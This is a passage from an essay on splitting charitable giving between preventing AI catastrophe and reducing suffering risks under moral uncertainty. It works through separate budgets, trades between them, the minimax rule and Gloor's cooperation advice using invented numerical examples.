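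The successor has a new team and a somewhat different scope. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund prioritizes technical AI safety and AI governance. It is open to work on digital sentience, the possibility that computer programs can feel, but expects this and other topics beyond catastrophic risk to make up a small minority of grants. The announcement doesn't name s-risks as a focus. A mitigation project could still apply, but it would compete for money in a fund whose main aim is to reduce global catastrophic risks.

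Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains how this affects the fund, which relied on both. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready to be evaluated. Even if that fund does well, Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give it everything, because it wants to serve donors with a range of worldviews. This is small-scale diversification across ways to reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't address how much weight to give suffering.

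A donor who wants part of their money to follow a suffering-focused view therefore has to set up that budget themselves or give directly to the few organisations in the field.

### Shares that match credences

Harry Lloyd's property rights approach gives separate budgets a philosophical basis. As in his work with Kaczmarek and Plant, each moral view starts with a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view. The views can then spend their shares separately or trade. Unlike Karnofsky's proposal, the approach specifies how large each share is and deals only with moral uncertainty.

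In the worked example, suppose the donor appoints two managers, one to spend by the symmetric view and one by the tenfold view. Returns grow with the square root of spending, and each manager can see what the other does. At 50% credence in each view, each manager controls half the money. The symmetric manager wants 87% of the total to go to prevention and so spends that entire half on it. The tenfold manager wants 88% to go to mitigation and spends the other half on that, so the total is split evenly.

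At 10% credence in the tenfold view, the suffering-focused manager puts 10% of the money into mitigation. The symmetric manager wants about 13% of the total to go there, so they add only three percentage points and put the rest of their budget into prevention. Mitigation gets about 13%, the same as if the donor had no credence in the tenfold view. A separate suffering-focused budget therefore doesn't change the split when that credence is below about 13%, or below about 20% if returns diminish as fast as Karnofsky supposed.

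The donor can prevent this by telling the managers to ignore each other, so that each divides their share as if it were the only money.

| Credence in the tenfold view | Prevention's share if managers adjust to each other | Prevention's share if managers ignore each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 87% |
| 10% | 87% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 27% |
| 90% | 12% | 20% |

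Real funders face the same problem when they want to support the same project, because each would rather let the others pay. Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which the Long-Term Future Fund will spend much of its remaining money, splits the cost of such projects among the interested funders in proportion to how much each is giving away. If the donor's managers followed this rule at 10% credence in the suffering-focused view, the symmetric manager would pay for nine tenths of the mitigation both want. The suffering-focused manager could then spend the money saved on further mitigation, and prevention's share would fall to about 79%.

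The rule relies on funders honestly reporting what they want. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi, one of the platform's evaluators, concedes that funders can game the process somewhat but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

### Sempere's objection

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere criticises funders that give each cause a fixed sum every year. He measures the good done in one cause in "greens" and in the other in "reds". If a funder pays for a grant worth 10 greens and turns down an equally expensive one worth 2 reds, it values 10 greens more than 2 reds. If it also prefers 3 reds to 5 greens, one green must be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds to that funder. If the green projects are worse the next year and the red ones better, but the sums stay the same, the new choices can imply a range that doesn't overlap with the old one.

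To see the loss, suppose the donor spends over two years, with constant returns and equal budgets for the two views. In the first year, prevention is twice as effective as usual, so spending the whole budget on it would be worth 2.10 on the symmetric view and 0.30 on the tenfold view. In the second year, prevention is back to normal and mitigation is twice as effective as usual, so spending the whole budget on mitigation would be worth 0.80 on both views.

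| Plan | Symmetric view, two-year total | Tenfold view, two-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Half to each every year | 2.175 | 0.825 |
| All to prevention, then all to mitigation | 2.90 | 1.10 |

Both plans spend the same total on each kind of work, but the second is a third better on both views. The fixed budgets also imply contradictory values. In the first year, moving the whole budget from mitigation to prevention would add 1.70 units on the symmetric view and subtract 0.10 on the tenfold view. Refusing to move money makes sense only if one unit on the tenfold view is worth at least 17 units on the symmetric view. In the second year, refusing to move money the other way makes sense only if that unit is worth less than 0.4 units on the symmetric view.

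Separate budgets can also miss gains within a single year. With constant returns and 50% credence, prevention and mitigation each get half the money. This split is worth 0.725 on the symmetric view and 0.275 on the tenfold view. The compromise project, alignment research designed to fail less badly, would be worth more on both views (0.80 and 0.35), but neither manager acting alone would choose it.

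| Symmetric manager funds | Suffering-focused manager funds | Symmetric view | Tenfold view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Mitigation | 0.725 | 0.275 |
| Compromise | Mitigation | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Prevention | Compromise | 0.925 | 0.25 |
| Compromise | Compromise | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Each manager gets a better result by their own standards by choosing the project their view ranks first, whatever the other manager does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the best choice for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

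The loss is much smaller if returns diminish separately for each project. With square-root returns, the managers would put about 25% of the money into the compromise project without any deal, because returns on their favourite projects soon fall. A deal could raise that to about 41%, but would improve the result by only about 3% on the tenfold view and hardly at all on the symmetric view. The objection is therefore most serious when one project can absorb a lot of money without becoming less effective, or when opportunities vary greatly from year to year.

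### Trade between the budgets

The obvious remedy is to let the managers trade. In the two-year case, the suffering-focused manager lends money for prevention in the first year and gets it back for mitigation in the second. Open Philanthropy had this kind of deal in mind in 2018, when it suggested that a worldview might get more capital if the opportunities under it were especially good. The managers don't need a common unit to make such a deal, because each only has to compare this year's projects with next year's by the standards of their own view.

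In the single-year case, the managers can agree to fund the compromise project together. If the suffering-focused manager moves £1 from mitigation to the compromise, both views gain only if the symmetric manager moves more than 25p but less than £1.60 to it from prevention. Any amount in that range benefits both, so mutual benefit alone doesn't determine the terms.

Sempere considers this a serious weakness, because the terms would depend on arbitrary things like each side's starting position, negotiating skill or stubbornness. He suspects that a funder would often do better to ask how much it values results in each area, then spend so that the last dollar is equally valuable in every area and year. But that requires estimates that don't yet exist. In his judgment, methods for estimating value are fairly advanced in global health, early-stage in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative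 long-term work. He thinks a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could improve them for less than $10 million.

Better estimates would help the donor find good trades, but they wouldn't provide a common unit for comparing value across the two views. Even without one, the donor can use trade to rule out any plan that is worse than another on both views.

A donor with two imaginary managers can simply carry out the deal. Trade between two separate funders is harder because each would do better by its own standards if it broke the agreement while the other kept it. They would need a contract, joint payments or a reputation for keeping promises. If the deal runs over several years, the funder that pays first also has to trust the other to have the money later.

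### How to draw the worldviews

The result also depends on which worldviews get a budget. The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to the usual division into long-term giving, near-term giving for humans only and near-term giving that includes animals. He thinks the humans-only worldview is poorly justified because it seems to depend on caring only about one's own species. He thinks reasonable funders are more likely to be unsure how far to trust calculations about speculative projects, and how the total value of improving human lives, including indirect benefits, compares with the value of work that only reduces suffering.

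Chappell therefore proposes separate budgets for pure suffering reduction (which would include animal welfare), reliable growth in human capacities (global health) and long shots with very high stakes (work on existential risk). He describes this as a new justification for roughly the existing practice. Critics reply that practice would have to change a great deal, because a funder that wanted to increase human capacities might stop helping the poorest people and favour those most able to contribute to the economy.

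Mitigation of AI risk is hard to place in this scheme because it is both a way to reduce suffering and a long shot. Where a donor places it can matter more than the donor's credences. Suppose a donor has 50% credence that long-term work matters most and, independently, 30% credence in the tenfold view. If the donor allocates a single long-term budget according to the symmetric view, mitigation gets 13% of half the money, or about 6% of the total. If the donor also divides the long-term budget by moral view, the suffering-focused part is 15% of the total, and all of it goes to mitigation.

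The other 15% for suffering-focused views would follow a near-term outlook and might go to farm animals. The donor therefore has to decide separately how much of the suffering-focused budget to risk on the far future, since it may not all go to mitigation.

### The minimax defence

Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk-neutral, so he bases his case for diversification on diminishing returns and cooperation. Another defence works even if returns are constant. It applies the minimax rule, under which a donor minimises the worst possible shortfall. The shortfall on a moral view is the difference between the best the donor could have achieved on that view and what the donor's budget achieves.

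Let x be the share of the money that goes to prevention. On the symmetric view, the best possible result is 1.05, and the shortfall is 0.65(1 − x). On the tenfold view, the best result is 0.40, and the shortfall with the shared suffering unit is 0.25x. Increasing x reduces one shortfall and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.65(1 − x) = 0.25x,

which gives x = 0.65/0.90, or about 72%. Unlike MEC, the rule recommends a real split, and it does so with constant returns.

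But it still depends on the choice of unit. With the shared happiness unit, the shortfall on the tenfold view is 2.5x, and prevention's share falls to about 21%. These figures match the break-even credences under MEC, because setting the two shortfalls equal gives the same equation. If the donor instead measures each shortfall as a fraction of the gap between the better and the worse project on that view, prevention's share is 50%.

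The rule also ignores credence. A donor with 1% credence in the tenfold view would split the money the same way as one with 99% credence, as long as both consider the two views possible. Adding a view on which suffering matters a thousand times as much would change the split even if the donor thought it very improbable. With the shared happiness unit, prevention's share would drop to about 0.2%, so a rule meant to keep the donor from acting on only one view can direct nearly all the money according to one.

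The caution behind the rule also faces a moral objection. Suppose a funder can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a fair coin flip. A sufficiently cautious funder prefers the certain result. But each of the two people would rather have a 60% chance of help than a 50% chance, so a funder who acts for their sake has little reason to insist on certainty.

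Defenders of diversification can reply that complete risk neutrality also has strange results, such as paying any finite price for a gamble with an infinite average payoff. Some also trust their judgment that nobody should stake everything on numbers that are little better than guesses. This is a reasonable motive for avoiding extremes, but the size of the split remains a matter of judgment.

### Harm between budgets and Gloor's advice

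Under separate budgets, each manager controls their own money, but one manager's spending can still do harm by the other's standards. Suppose alignment research cuts the probability of failure from 20% to 19% but raises the share of suffering failures from 5% to 8% by producing more near misses. Spending everything on it would be worth 0.48 on the symmetric view and −0.42 on the tenfold view. The symmetric manager still prefers it to mitigation, which is worth 0.40. With equal budgets and constant returns, the research then does 0.21 units of harm on the tenfold view and mitigation does 0.20 units of good, so by the suffering-focused manager's standards the donor would have done slightly better to give nothing.

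Ownership alone doesn't determine whether the symmetric manager should compensate the other, but Gloor's later work supports doing so. He recommends giving extra weight to projects that are good on other people's values and less to projects that are bad on them, and offsetting expected harm with targeted work against s-risks. Here, offsetting by moving money from the research to mitigation would lose only 0.08 units per full budget on the symmetric view and gain 0.82 on the tenfold view.

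The cost of offsetting depends on how the harm arises. Suppose there is no near-miss effect, but the good future contains 20 units of suffering. Prevention is then worth −0.05 on the tenfold view, and £1 of mitigation offsets £8 of prevention. In the near-miss case, offsetting £1 of research takes slightly more than £1 of mitigation. These figures are invented, and a real donor would have to estimate the harm before knowing how much to offset.

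Gloor applies the same standard to people with suffering-focused views when he objects to sabotage. They can usually find ways to reduce suffering that others welcome or at least accept. He gives the example of two people who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but who disagree about how good the future will be. Their disagreement is about facts, but it would justify sabotage as much as a disagreement about values would. Nothing good would come of it if each tried to undermine the other whenever they failed to agree.

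He thinks a project can be worth funding if it does a little harm on one plausible view and a great deal of good on another, so people don't have to avoid everything that is negative on someone else's view. But he wants a portfolio to avoid doing large harm to one side unless it does much more good for the other.

Gloor considers cooperation a stronger reason for this kind of portfolio than moral uncertainty, because it applies even to people who are certain of their values. He also suggests that people could agree to serve whatever views they would reach after long reflection, weighted by how likely each view is. Someone who is truly unsure of their values has no motive to seek an advantage for one side. But such an agreement would work only if people knew roughly where reflection leads, and thoughtful people still disagree widely about that.

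### Alignment research that both views might support

Gloor's main practical recommendation is to look for projects that both sides rate highly, and he expects to find many in AI safety and AI policy. The worked example shows how demanding this test is. The compromise project's scores correspond to research that would cut the chance of failure by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of a suffering failure by 0.3 points. Splitting the money equally between prevention and mitigation would cut them by 0.5 and 0.225 points. To beat separate budgets on both views, a single project has to achieve about half of what prevention would achieve with all the money, and rather more than half of what mitigation would.

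Research that helps with both problems can fail this test. Suppose a project would cut the chance of failure by 0.3 points and the chance of a suffering failure by 0.35 points. It would be worth more than separate budgets on the tenfold view (0.38 compared with 0.275) but less on the symmetric view (0.65 compared with 0.725). The suffering-focused manager should fund it, but the symmetric manager would agree to replace both budgets with it only in return for something else.

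Work on malicious personas in language models, such as inoculation prompting, is a good candidate because people who fear extinction and people who fear deliberate cruelty both have reason to want it. But the experiments measure how models behave, and nobody knows how much this work would lower the chance of either kind of failure in a much more powerful system. Commercial developers also already use inoculation prompting, so a suffering-focused donor who pays for more of it might only replace money that others would have spent.

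Gloor favours work on AI systems that people can monitor, correct and shut down, and this work also suits both views. Large funders already support it, so a donor with a small suffering-focused budget would probably add more by funding a neglected part of it, such as studying which failures would be worst and making sure safeguards catch those first.

On the tenfold view, research on conflict between AI systems, such as the work on safe Pareto improvements, could be among the best uses of money, since a threat may involve creating suffering on purpose. It also has value on the symmetric view, because wars between AI systems could destroy much that is good, but it does less to keep humans in control. The manager of the symmetric budget might support it as part of a trade while spending most of their money elsewhere.

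Attempts to give an early AI a complete account of human values are the hardest case because they could bring about a very good future but also risk near misses. Gloor advises against them, and under his approach to offsetting, anyone who went ahead would have to pay for safeguards against the worst errors.

In more recent work, Gloor argues that nobody can tell whether ordinary alignment research makes s-risks more or less likely overall. AI companies would try to align their systems even without help from researchers worried about catastrophe, so those researchers' extra work probably affects s-risks less, for better or worse, than the best targeted measures do. If he is right, a portfolio made up mostly of alignment research could still reduce s-risks overall, provided it included enough targeted work.

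Alignment researchers may be the best people to do that targeted work. Gloor notes that the first people to study s-risks chose the subject because of their values, and that many lacked detailed knowledge of how modern AI systems learn. He asks alignment researchers who think about the larger picture to watch for features of AI systems that could lead to the worst outcomes, such as goals resembling human malice. A suffering-focused budget could pay for some of their time. They would use skills already developed for preventing catastrophe, and they wouldn't need to share the donor's moral view.
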